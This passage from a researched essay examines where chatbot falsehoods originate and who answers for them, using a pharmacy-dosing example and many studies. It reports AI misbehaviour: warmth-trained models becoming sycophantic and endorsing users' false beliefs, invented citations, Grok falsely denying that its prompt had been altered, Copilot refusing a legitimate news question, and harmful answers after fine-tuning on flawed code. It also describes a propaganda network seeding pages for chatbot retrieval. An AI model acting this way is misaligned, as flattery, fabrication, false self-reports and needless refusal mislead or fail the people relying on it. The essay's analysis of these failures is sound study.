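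The exact percentages are uncertain. Naboulsi alone labelled the sample used to check the automatic judge, and about a fifth of the citations the judge marked as fake in that sample were real. The judge also became stricter partway through the study. A more conservative version of the analysis reduced the gap between asking for citations and asking for length from 28 points to 13. Base models often cited nothing, which helps explain their low rates. One of the added base models, Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated more when asked for sources, as the post-trained models did. The study included no closed models, so it provides little evidence about current commercial assistants.

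Even so, a deployer can act on the result without knowing its cause. A pharmacy that tells its chatbot to back every claim with a study, but gives it no studies to search, may lead it to invent them. In Naboulsi's study, stating that uncertainty was preferable cut the share of answers with any citation from 68% to 32%. *I-CALM* (2026) puts the payoffs for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions into the prompt, so a deployer can encourage abstention without retraining the model.

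### When another company trains the model further

A fine-tuner may start with a model that abstains well and make it worse at abstaining. Teaching a model facts about one's business, the obvious reason to fine-tune, carries a risk that Zorik Gekhman and colleagues examined in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They first asked a Google model each question several times to find out which ones it could already answer. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equal-sized training sets with different shares of facts that were new to it.

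The model learned unknown facts more slowly than known ones. As it learned the unknown facts, it began to get other questions wrong that it could previously answer, and these errors increased roughly in proportion to the number of new facts learned. This is probably because such training teaches a model to state things that its existing knowledge does not support. Kalai and colleagues describe hallucination as first falling and then rising during training. Stopping training early therefore avoids much of the harm, as does leaving out the unknown facts.

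This result suggests that a pharmacy's current doses belong in documents that the chatbot can fetch and staff can correct. It concerns short factual questions and one older model, and it does not rule out adding knowledge through fine-tuning.

A change of tone can have a similar effect. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher of the University of Oxford trained five models, including GPT-4o, to reply with more warmth and empathy. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), they report that the warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the original models' on consequential tasks, including medical questions. The warm models were also more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Training the models to be cold did not reduce accuracy in the same way,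 so the warmth itself seems to matter. A customer-service company has good reason to want a warm chatbot, and a worried parent is the kind of user for whom the effect was strongest.

Narrow training data can also have wide effects. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. They found that the model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions and did worse on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. Their study first appeared in 2025 and was published in *Nature* in 2026. Researchers at OpenAI got comparable results in 2025 by training models on wrong advice in a single field, such as health or car maintenance. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the change. Both teams used deliberately bad data, so a few outdated help articles in a company's training set are unlikely to cause damage on this scale.

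### What a fine-tuner can find out

Intercom can detect most of these problems in its model Apex without the original training text, because it can give the same questions to Apex and the model it started with and compare their errors and abstentions. Gekhman and colleagues identified unknown facts just by questioning the model, and any fine-tuner can do the same.

The choice of test questions matters more than their number. The warm models in the Oxford study did about as well as the originals on standard tests of ability, so a fine-tuner that ran only those tests would have missed the problem. For a pharmacy's chatbot, the tests should include medicines outside the training set, customers who confidently state a wrong dose, and anxious customers. Intercom reportedly rewarded Apex for resolved conversations, so a test for agreeable but false answers is particularly important.

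Whether a fine-tuner could have foreseen a problem depends on when it trained the model. Betley and colleagues' result surprised many specialists in early 2025, and it would be harsh to blame a small company for not predicting it. By December 2026, the risks of training a model on new facts, on narrow data or to sound warm are public knowledge. A company that fine-tunes a model for medical questions without comparing it with the original has skipped an easy precaution.

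Only the developer knows which rewards it used, which examples trained the model to abstain, and which faults it found and suppressed before release. A fine-tuner can discover that a model no longer abstains when it lacks the answer, but may be unable to tell whether the fine-tuning data caused this or exposed a weakness that the developer's training had only superficially suppressed. If the developer had published its tests of abstention and sycophancy, the fine-tuner could at least rerun them. With a closed model, the fine-tuner also has to rely on the developer to examine the model's internal workings.

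## What the deployed product contributes

A deployer usually cannot change a model's weights, but it decides which model to use, which subjects to allow, which documents the model receives and how the answer appears. Each decision can prevent a falsehood or introduce one that the model would not have produced by itself.

### A test of four finished products

Much of the evidence about finished products comes from a test of how AI assistants answer news questions, run by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of four assistants in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and editorializing.

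| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The 45% figure includes true statements with a bad link or too little context, so it is not a rate of false answers. The figure for significant accuracy problems was 20%, ranging only from 18% to 22% across the assistants. The assistants differed far more in how they handled sources, which depends heavily on the product's design.

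The test itself probably made some of the sourcing look worse. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's material where possible. Gemini often used phrases such as "according to" the broadcaster but linked to something else or to nothing, and the EBU suspects the request prompted this. The broadcasters who judged the answers also have a commercial interest in how AI companies treat their journalism.

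The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Among the BBC's own answers, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, even though the first round used paid versions of three of the assistants. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* said that EBU members wanted to repeat the research on a rolling basis. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reported that the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, so the examples are now more useful than the percentages.

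### Choosing the model and its subjects

A deployer that can choose its model can avoid many errors through that choice alone. On the Artificial Analysis test of factual knowledge, GPT-5.5 gave about three times as many wrong answers as Claude Fable 5.2.

The deployer's choice of model version also affects the output. Developers often offer a dated version that stays the same and a general name that always leads to the newest one. A deployer that uses the general name gets improvements automatically, but it could also get a fault like the sycophancy OpenAI introduced into GPT-4o in April 2025. With a dated version, the deployer can rerun its own test questions before switching, at least until the developer retires that version.

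Restricting the subjects a chatbot will discuss is a cruder measure. A pharmacy that forbids its chatbot to discuss children's doses keeps it from giving correct doses as well as wrong ones. NRK, Norway's public broadcaster, asked Copilot about a doctor accused of abusing patients, one of the country's biggest recent news stories. Copilot replied that the topic was off limits, possibly because a filter had reacted to the mention of abuse. Such refusals were rare in the EBU's test, occurring for 17 of 3,113 questions.

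### When only the instructions change

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users had asked about baseball, video games or the renaming of a streaming service, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, posted a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and Grok replied about attacks on white farmers. South Africa's government strongly denies that there is a genocide.

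According to xAI's account, quoted by IT-Online, someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt and bypassed the company's review process. The new text "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI mentioned no change to the model. The replies appeared to have stopped by the following day. Golbeck had already guessed that someone had hard-coded the answer, because Grok kept making nearly identical points and chatbots' replies normally vary.

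Users could not find the cause by asking Grok. When CNBC asked whether it had been programmed to promote the claim, Grok said it had not, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. A chatbot's description of its own instructions is therefore poor evidence of what they are.

In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI again found the cause in the prompt. Its engineers traced the behaviour to three lines by testing the prompt with parts removed (Willison, 2025). These included instructions not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. In a statement quoted in Wccftech's *Grok meltdown*, xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model".

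That goes too far. A different model with the same three lines might have been rude without being antisemitic, so the model's tendencies were probably part of the cause. xAI's response to another fault that month better reflected the model's role. Grok 4 had been looking up Musk's opinions before it answered sensitive questions. xAI changed the prompt at once to patch this weakness in the model and announced that a fix to the model itself was "in the works", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

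After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts so that the public could review changes. But Willison searched the published history and could not find one of the lines that xAI blamed in July, so outsiders who relied on that history would not have known Grok's full instructions. These incidents show that a deployer can make a model produce falsehoods without training it, but they don't show how two separate firms should share the blame, because xAI both develops and deploys Grok.

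### How retrieval moves the error

A model without retrieval has to produce a dose from what it absorbed in training. With retrieval it can read the dose from a page, so the answer depends on whether the page is right, whether the search program finds it, and whether the model reads it correctly. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot receives 1,000 questions, with these invented rates:

| What the search program fetches | Questions | Chance of a false answer | False answers |
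|---|---|---|---|
| A correct page | 900 | 2%, from misreading it | 18 |
| A false or outdated page | 40 | 90%, from repeating it | 36 |
| Nothing useful | 60 | 30%, from guessing | 18 |

Half of the 72 false answers come from the 4% of questions for which the search program fetched a bad page. A model that reads more accurately would not prevent these errors, and could repeat the bad pages more faithfully. The pharmacy could prevent them by correcting its articles. A search program that found more of the right pages would reduce the guesses, while misreading depends mostly on whoever trained the model.

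The EBU's test produced examples of all three. Using numbers from a correct page, ChatGPT wrongly stated that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events "analysed" in 2024, or 11%. According to the source, researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219, so the correct proportion was 25 of 29, or 86%.

Copilot relied on a 2006 BBC article when it reported in 2025 that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Perplexity used a satirical column about Tesla owners in an otherwise factual answer without saying it was satire. The column was never meant as fact, and neither was the sentence about dragons that Weidinger and colleagues gave as an example of misleading training text. Careful selection of training data would not have kept the column out of the answer, because Perplexity's search program fetched it after training.

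When Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, it answered that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. Treating missing information as a denial is a particular danger for a business that restricts its chatbot to its own articles. If none of a pharmacy's articles mentions alcohol, its chatbot may tell a customer that a tablet does not interact with alcohol.

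A bad citation is a separate fault, because the statement it accompanies can be true. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, called some of the links it checked "ceremonial citations", which gave an impression of research but did not support the claims. Other links led to pages that had never existed. Both kinds would mislead a customer who judges an answer by its number of links.

Legal research tools can give false or unsupported answers even when they search a well-kept collection of sources. In 2024, Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested three commercial tools with just over 200 questions for their paper *Hallucination-Free?*. The tools searched their publishers' own collections of cases and legal guidance, yet 17% to 33% of their answers were hallucinated. The rate for GPT-4, which had no such collection, was 43%. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated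 if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it, so the rates for false statements alone are lower.

One tool, Lexis+ AI, answered a question about abortion law with a standard that the US Supreme Court had overturned in 2022. The old judgment was real and had once been good law. To avoid the error, the tool had to detect that a later judgment had overruled it, and a search for similar wording does not show that. These tools have changed since 2024 and the rates are probably out of date, but a pharmacy with an old and a new article on the same syrup faces the same difficulty.

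### Websites made to be fetched

Retrieval also gives propagandists an easier way to influence answers than poisoning a model's training data, since a page can reach an answer soon after it goes online. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that spread pro-Kremlin claims. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten chatbots had repeated the network's false narratives in 33% of their answers. It had tested them on 15 such narratives, according to the AI Incident Database.

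The headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) places the problem in training data, but the article quotes NewsGuard accusing the network of "deliberately infiltrating the retrieved data" of chatbots. The difference affects who is responsible, because only a developer can clean training data, while a deployer that runs its own search can block a website the same day.

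Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, running each chatbot four separate times in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) referred to a Pravda site. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers in which the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation.

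All 34 references came from questions about narrow claims that reputable media had hardly covered, rather than widely debunked ones. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids", subjects with few good sources, more than manipulation. But the two explanations overlap. A network that publishes on subjects nobody else covers will fill the voids whether or not it means to influence chatbots, and the researchers accept that somebody may create a void on purpose.

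In their results, Copilot, which Microsoft built on OpenAI's models, supplied nearly all the references to Pravda sites, while ChatGPT supplied few or none. The two products may have used different versions of the models, but their search systems are a likely reason for the gap. Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers, although, like ChatGPT, it rarely or never cited Pravda. Blocking the sites would have improved Copilot's sources but might have done little for Gemini's accuracy.

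A deployer that blocks every Pravda address may still retrieve Pravda claims indirectly, through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes how Wikipedia contributors used Pravda sites as references. In the EBU's test, Radio-Canada found that 58% of the 108 sources in its ChatGPT answers were Wikipedia pages.

More recent results are better. In 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that every chatbot caught the falsehood in a question about why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the claims,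 but the AI summaries above search results did worse. Google's AI Overviews, the subject of a court ruling in Munich, are summaries of this type. The summaries may do worse because they run on weaker models or have less opportunity to compare sources.

### The same model with and without documents

The strongest evidence for supplying documents comes from a 2026 experiment by Hu and colleagues on pairs of similar scientists. Including profiles in the prompt almost eliminated the errors. The researchers chose the profiles themselves, so the experiment measured how well models use the text they are given, but not the risk of retrieving the wrong page.

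Live search can help nearly as much on suitable questions. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-4o answered 38% of the SimpleQA questions correctly from memory, and that a version trained to search the web answered 90% correctly. Those questions all have short answers that are already on the web, but a customer's question about a new medicine or last night's news may not have such an answer.

Search can also make a model less likely to decline a question. The EBU cites NewsGuard's finding that chatbots left 31% of its questions unanswered in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had adopted live search. They also repeated false claims about the news at nearly twice the earlier rate. The models changed during that year too, so search may not have been the cause. But a model with search can answer from a fetched page when it might otherwise have declined, and the page may be wrong.

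### How strictly to check the answer

A deployer can have a second model compare each sentence of an answer with the retrieved documents and block any sentence the documents do not support before the user sees it. This could catch an error like the one in the Air Canada case, in which a chatbot contradicted a page on the airline's own website, but it cannot catch a false claim repeated from the documents themselves.

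How strict the check should be depends on how rare the errors are. In the pharmacy example, no fetched page supports 36 of the 72 false answers. Suppose the check catches 80% of these 36 and wrongly blocks 5% of the 928 correct answers. It would stop about 29 false answers and 46 correct ones, and let 43 false answers through. This trade-off is good if a pharmacist can take over the blocked questions, but much worse if the customer only gets an error message.

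Deployers also have to decide whether the model may draw on its training data when the documents don't cover a question. A ban prevents guesses about doses, but it also blocks correct general knowledge, such as the advice to call an ambulance for a seizure.

### Length, tone and links

A length limit saves reading time but can remove the words that make an answer true. Copilot gave the shortest answers in the EBU's test, and 23% of them had significant problems with missing context, compared with around 10% for the other assistants. The Swedish broadcaster SVT thought brevity was the likely reason. If a pharmacy limits replies to two sentences, a customer may read "Most people take ibuprofen without any problems" but not the warning about ulcers that would have been in the third sentence.

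Longer answers can mislead in a different way, by making errors look credible. Several broadcasters found ChatGPT's long, well-structured replies convincing until they checked the details. A confident tone can have the same effect. Gemini produced a reply for Yle that denied NASA astronauts had been stuck in space and suggested the user was thinking of a science fiction film. In fact, two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. An instruction to admit doubt might have softened the reply, but it would not have corrected the error.

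Links let users check an answer if they lead somewhere useful. In the EBU's test, 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page. Perplexity gave the Belgian broadcaster VRT nine links for one answer but used only three, and the rest included an article about a mumps outbreak. Some journalists needed several hours to check a single answer. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). A deployer should therefore not treat links as a substitute for its own checks. The pharmacy could show the relevant sentence from the leaflet, with its date, below the answer so that the customer would not have to open a link.

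### After a complaint

If a customer complains about a wrong dose, the deployer needs a record of the conversation, the system prompt, the model version and the fetched pages. If the wrong number appears in a fetched page, it came from that page. If the page had the right number, the model misread or ignored it. If the search program fetched nothing relevant, the model probably guessed.

The deployer can then repeat the question with one part changed, as xAI did with the lines of its prompt. It has to do this many times because answers vary. Alyukov and colleagues found that Gemini's verdict on a false claim differed between runs of the same question in 17% of comparisons. A fault that appears in one run out of six has a 58% chance of not appearing in three reruns and a 16% chance of not appearing in ten.

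Correcting the article or the prompt protects later customers, but the parent who already has the wrong dose will not see the change. A deployer that has the parent's contact details can send them a correction. After the May incident, xAI deleted Grok's posts and promised a team to monitor its answers around the clock, because automated systems had not been enough. A small pharmacy will depend on complaints, so it will not hear from customers who never learn that an answer was false.

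### Errors the deployer can and cannot trace

Some errors are visible only at the deployer's end. No developer can know that a branch now closes at eight, that the search program ranks a deleted leaflet above the current one, or that the chatbot's layout cuts off a warning on small phones. The pharmacy knows which articles are out of date, while Intercom has the records of what its search program fetched, so either could miss a fault that would be obvious to someone with both.

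A deployer can also check whether the model uses the documents by putting a fictitious dose in a test copy of an article and seeing whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model is relying on its memory, and correcting the real article may not correct the chatbot's answers.

Deployers find it much harder to detect a falsehood that none of their own documents contradict. If the model has learned a planted claim about an obscure medicine, the pharmacy will discover it only if it happens to ask the right question and check the answer elsewhere. The developer could at least tell the pharmacy which subjects the training data barely covers. The developer also knows whether the training data included a public medical test. If it did, the model may score well on that test only because it has seen the answers.

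A deployer using a closed model may notice that answers have become worse overnight but be unable to tell whether the developer changed the weights, a filter or a hidden instruction. In the deployer's own records, the prompt, documents and model name would be the same as the day before.

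## What users contribute

Suppose a parent asks a pharmacy's chatbot, "She had her 10 ml of syrup at noon, so when can she have the next 10?" The right dose is 5 ml. The parent has supplied the false number, and a chatbot that answers only with a time will seem to confirm it.

Users phrase the question, judge the answer, act on it and sometimes pass it on. The companies behind the chatbot can influence the first two steps much more than the last two.

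| What the user does | Pharmacy example | What the companies can change |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases the question | The parent assumes a wrong dose, asks "A bit more is fine, isn't it?" or leaves out the child's weight. | The developer can train the model to correct false premises and ask for missing facts. The deployer can have the chatbot ask for the weight first. |
| Judges the answer | The parent decides whether 10 ml sounds right. | The developer can train the model to express doubt. The deployer can show the leaflet beside the answer. |
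| Acts on it | The parent pours the syrup. | The deployer can send dose questions to a pharmacist, but cannot see what happens in the kitchen. |
| Passes it on | The parent posts the dose in a group chat. | Very little, once the text has left the chatbot. |

### A trial of medical decisions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 1,298 adults in the UK could use a language model to decide what to do about an illness. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which somebody falls ill in everyday life, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering. Participants worked through up to two scenarios each, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice.

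The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models or to a control group, which could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
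| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks it afterwards | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants with a model, which implies that at most roughly 48% of the control group named one. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right level of care, so the models gave participants no measurable help with that decision. About 43% of all choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and every group tended to underestimate the urgency.

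Part of the gap between the models and the participants may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included one matching condition, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so anyone who gave a longer list had an advantage. The participants were also not ill, and a real patient might describe the symptoms more carefully or might panic.

### Where the exchange broke down

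Information was lost in both directions between participants and the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, the participant began by giving only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added symptoms later. Some participants asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which narrowed what the model was likely to discuss.

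Calling this carelessness would be harsh, because the scenarios deliberately included irrelevant details and the participants lacked the medical training to know which ones mattered. Doctors deal with the same difficulty by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between what a patient first says and the tidy case in a medical exam the "preformulation gap". It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the referral letter and the doctor's questions were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis.

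Participants often left the models' correct suggestions out of their answers. In at least 47% of the conversations where GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition, the participant's answer did not include one. This minimum assumes that everyone who succeeded with GPT-4o learned the condition from it. But the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Of the conditions that participants listed, 38.7% were right, so they did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

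Sometimes the fault lay with the model. Two participants described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The model correctly told one to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Users cannot fix this kind of inconsistency by phrasing their questions better. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues described a similar hypothetical error, in which a model mistook signs of an aneurysm for a hangover.

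A developer could not have predicted these failures from the usual tests. In several cases a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions, while the people using it scored below 20%. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did poorly on different scenarios than people did. A company has to test a medical chatbot on members of the public to find out whether they can use it safely.

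### Whether newer models would do better

The conversations took place between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced the three used. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but consider it unclear whether their users will do better too, and the later evidence on that question is indirect.

Missing facts seem to be the easier half of the problem. *MedClarify* (2026) describes a system whose follow-up questions cut diagnostic errors on incomplete cases by about 48% compared with a model that answered at once. A deployer can also help users before they type anything. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), users of a Google health app chose what they wanted help with, such as their medical history or questions for the doctor, before they began the conversation.

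Newer models still make some of the errors themselves. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared GPT-5.5 with two other models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes rated a case as less urgent than it was. Such results depend partly on how researchers ask the questions. One team reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies, but *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the rigid test format contributed to that figure.

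The user's knowledge probably matters a great deal. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The cases differed from those of Bean and colleagues, so the two trials are not directly comparable. But medical students know which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to discard, and the British participants struggled with both.

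### Warnings, doubt and citations

The simplest way to encourage caution is a standing notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed the experiments and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one randomised trial, that notice made no difference to how far medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. In another experiment, 400 people worked on logic and estimation problems. Disclaimers and highlighting of uncertain words each reduced their reliance on wrong answers in some settings, but neither reliably made people better at telling good advice from bad.

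Blanchard and colleagues see more promise in notices that describe where a system tends to fail than in general warnings, although few researchers have tested them. "This chatbot sometimes gets children's doses wrong" could help a parent more than a reminder that the chatbot can make mistakes.

Expressing doubt about a particular answer also has limited effects. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with a label of high or low confidence, some with a percentage, some with a set of sources and some with nothing. The indicators slightly changed people's opinion of the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. The experiment measured opinions and intentions, so it does not show whether the indicators would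 change what people do.

Interviews by the same researchers suggest one reason for the weak effect. Some of the eight users took "confidence" to mean the chance that the answer was right, and others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again.

Citations have stronger effects, some of them harmful. The controlled experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that clickable sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues infer that sources make answers easier to check, while an explanation may only make an answer feel complete.

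Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found a danger even for experts. They had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then with an AI answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right ones to wrong. When a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the outcome depended heavily on the citations:

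- If no source seemed to support the AI's answer, physicians kept their own in 23 of 25 cases.
- If at least one source seemed to support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23.

The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supportive sources at random, so these errors may have been harder to spot for reasons other than the sources. Still, in 15 cases a physician looked at the evidence, as users are supposed to, and gave up a correct answer.

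People also become less willing to admit ignorance when they have AI advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which they asked 3,132 people obscure film questions that the study's AI nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, where participants weren't paid for accuracy, access to the AI cut "I don't know" from 17% of responses to 1%. Correct answers fell from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100. Paying people for right answers and charging them for wrong ones helped only partly.

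The effect was just as strong when people saw the advice without asking for it. A company that puts an AI answer at the top of every page of search results therefore affects users' judgment before they have chosen whether to use AI. But it is easy to be careless about film trivia, and people may be more cautious about a child's medicine.

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed records of 489,283 real exchanges and found that users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the checkable answers they replied to. The records don't show whether users looked up any of the other answers elsewhere. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address, although the records may have lost some links. Users who want to check such an answer must often first find the source themselves.

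### Lawyers and invented cases

Courts have placed responsibility on users most clearly when lawyers filed citations that a model had invented. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for a passenger suing an airline cited court decisions that did not exist. One of them had got the decisions from ChatGPT, which replied that they were real when he asked. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must ensure that what they file is accurate. The lawyers had made matters worse by standing by the decisions after the court questioned whether they existed.

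Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a database of court decisions about hallucinated material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in December 2025. By 10 October 2026 it had reached 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the company Vaquill. The database includes only decisions that Charlotin has found, so the totals partly reflect how closely courts and opposing parties now check filings.

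Courts hold lawyers responsible for invented citations mainly because checking was already the lawyer's job. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts treat these citations as failures of professional verification and do not excuse them as errors of the tool. Using a tool made for lawyers is no defence either. In Charlotin's database, seven cases dated 23 April to 6 May 2026 list a financial penalty for a lawyer, and in three of those the tool was a legal research product.

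Another reason is the harm to others. The judge in *Mata* pointed out that fake cases waste the court's time, cost opponents time and money to expose, and may deprive clients of arguments based on real law. Some courts now make the lawyer who cited the fake cases cover part of the opponents' costs. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York lawyer had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his false citations.

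An invented citation can do more damage once other people repeat it. In May 2026 Georgia's supreme court threw out a trial court's order because both the prosecutor and the judge had relied on invented decisions. In Québec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award for the same reason. Anyone who looked up the cases could have caught the error at that stage, when neither the model's developer nor the maker of the legal software could have stopped it.

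Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, observes that false AI output still appears in court filings despite repeated warnings through court orders on AI use, formal ethics opinions and training courses. This fits the experiments on general warnings, and the users here are professionals who can lose money and reputation.

### Who can be expected to check

Lawyers accept a duty to check the output in return for a licence and a fee. They also have the training and databases to do it, and their mistakes harm clients and opponents who never chose to rely on a chatbot. Few of these reasons for holding users responsible apply to patients, who ask because they lack medical knowledge and who bear most of the harm themselves.

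The courts already draw a similar distinction. In the same two weeks of Charlotin's database, 25 cases involved people who represented themselves. None of them had to pay a penalty, and most received a warning. They could still lose an argument or have a document struck out because of the error, but the courts expected less of them.

A child has even less ability to judge an answer and no duty to do so. If a twelve-year-old asks how many tablets to take for a headache, a notice that AI can make mistakes does not make the child responsible for a false answer. The adults and companies that made the chatbot available are still responsible. The parent with the syrup is somewhere in between. Parents have a duty to look after their children and can read a label, but they cannot be expected to recognise a subtle interaction between two medicines.

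Porter and colleagues' condition that a duty must be achievable excludes a general duty to verify everything a chatbot says, but allows a duty to make a particular check that the user is able to make.

### Whether checking defeats the purpose

People use a chatbot to save the time it would take to find an answer themselves, and they lose that benefit if they have to repeat the search to check it. An instruction to verify everything, common in terms of use, therefore looks like a way of selling an answer without taking responsibility for it. Few users follow the instruction anyway. In a survey of 1,000 American users by Warren and colleagues, only 14 said that they always verified answers, and 39 said that they never did. About half said that sharing information with others was a reason to check it.

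The objection is strong when checking an answer takes as much effort as getting one without the model. A patient with a strange headache may be able to check a chatbot's advice only by calling a doctor, which the chatbot was supposed to make unnecessary. The objection is much weaker when an answer is hard to find but easy to confirm. A lawyer might spend hours searching for a useful precedent but needs only a minute to see whether a cited case exists. Reading the case to confirm that it supports the argument takes longer, though usually less time than the search would have.

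How much checking is sensible depends on the error rate and the stakes. Suppose one answer in 50 is false, and a one-minute check always catches the error. Checking is then worthwhile if acting on a false answer would cause the user more than 50 minutes' worth of trouble. A double dose of medicine would cause that much trouble, but a wrong film title would not. If only one answer in 500 is false, the threshold rises to 500 minutes. Sensible users will therefore check less as models improve, which is one reason to think a more accurate model can be more hazardous.

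How easily a user can check an answer depends partly on the deployer. When a pharmacy's chatbot gives a syrup dose as 10 ml, a parent with the bottle at hand can compare that with the label in a few seconds. If the pharmacy shows the dosing table under the chatbot's answer, the parent can check the dose just as easily before buying the syrup.

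## Does responsibility follow from origin?

If a pharmacy's chatbot tells a parent to give 10 ml of a syrup when the right dose is 5 ml, it seems natural to find out where the wrong number came from and to hold whoever was in charge there responsible. This argument from origin has three premises:

1. Someone can trace the falsehood to a particular stage, such as pre-training or deployment.
2. What happened at that stage caused the falsehood.
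3. Whoever causes a harm should answer for it.

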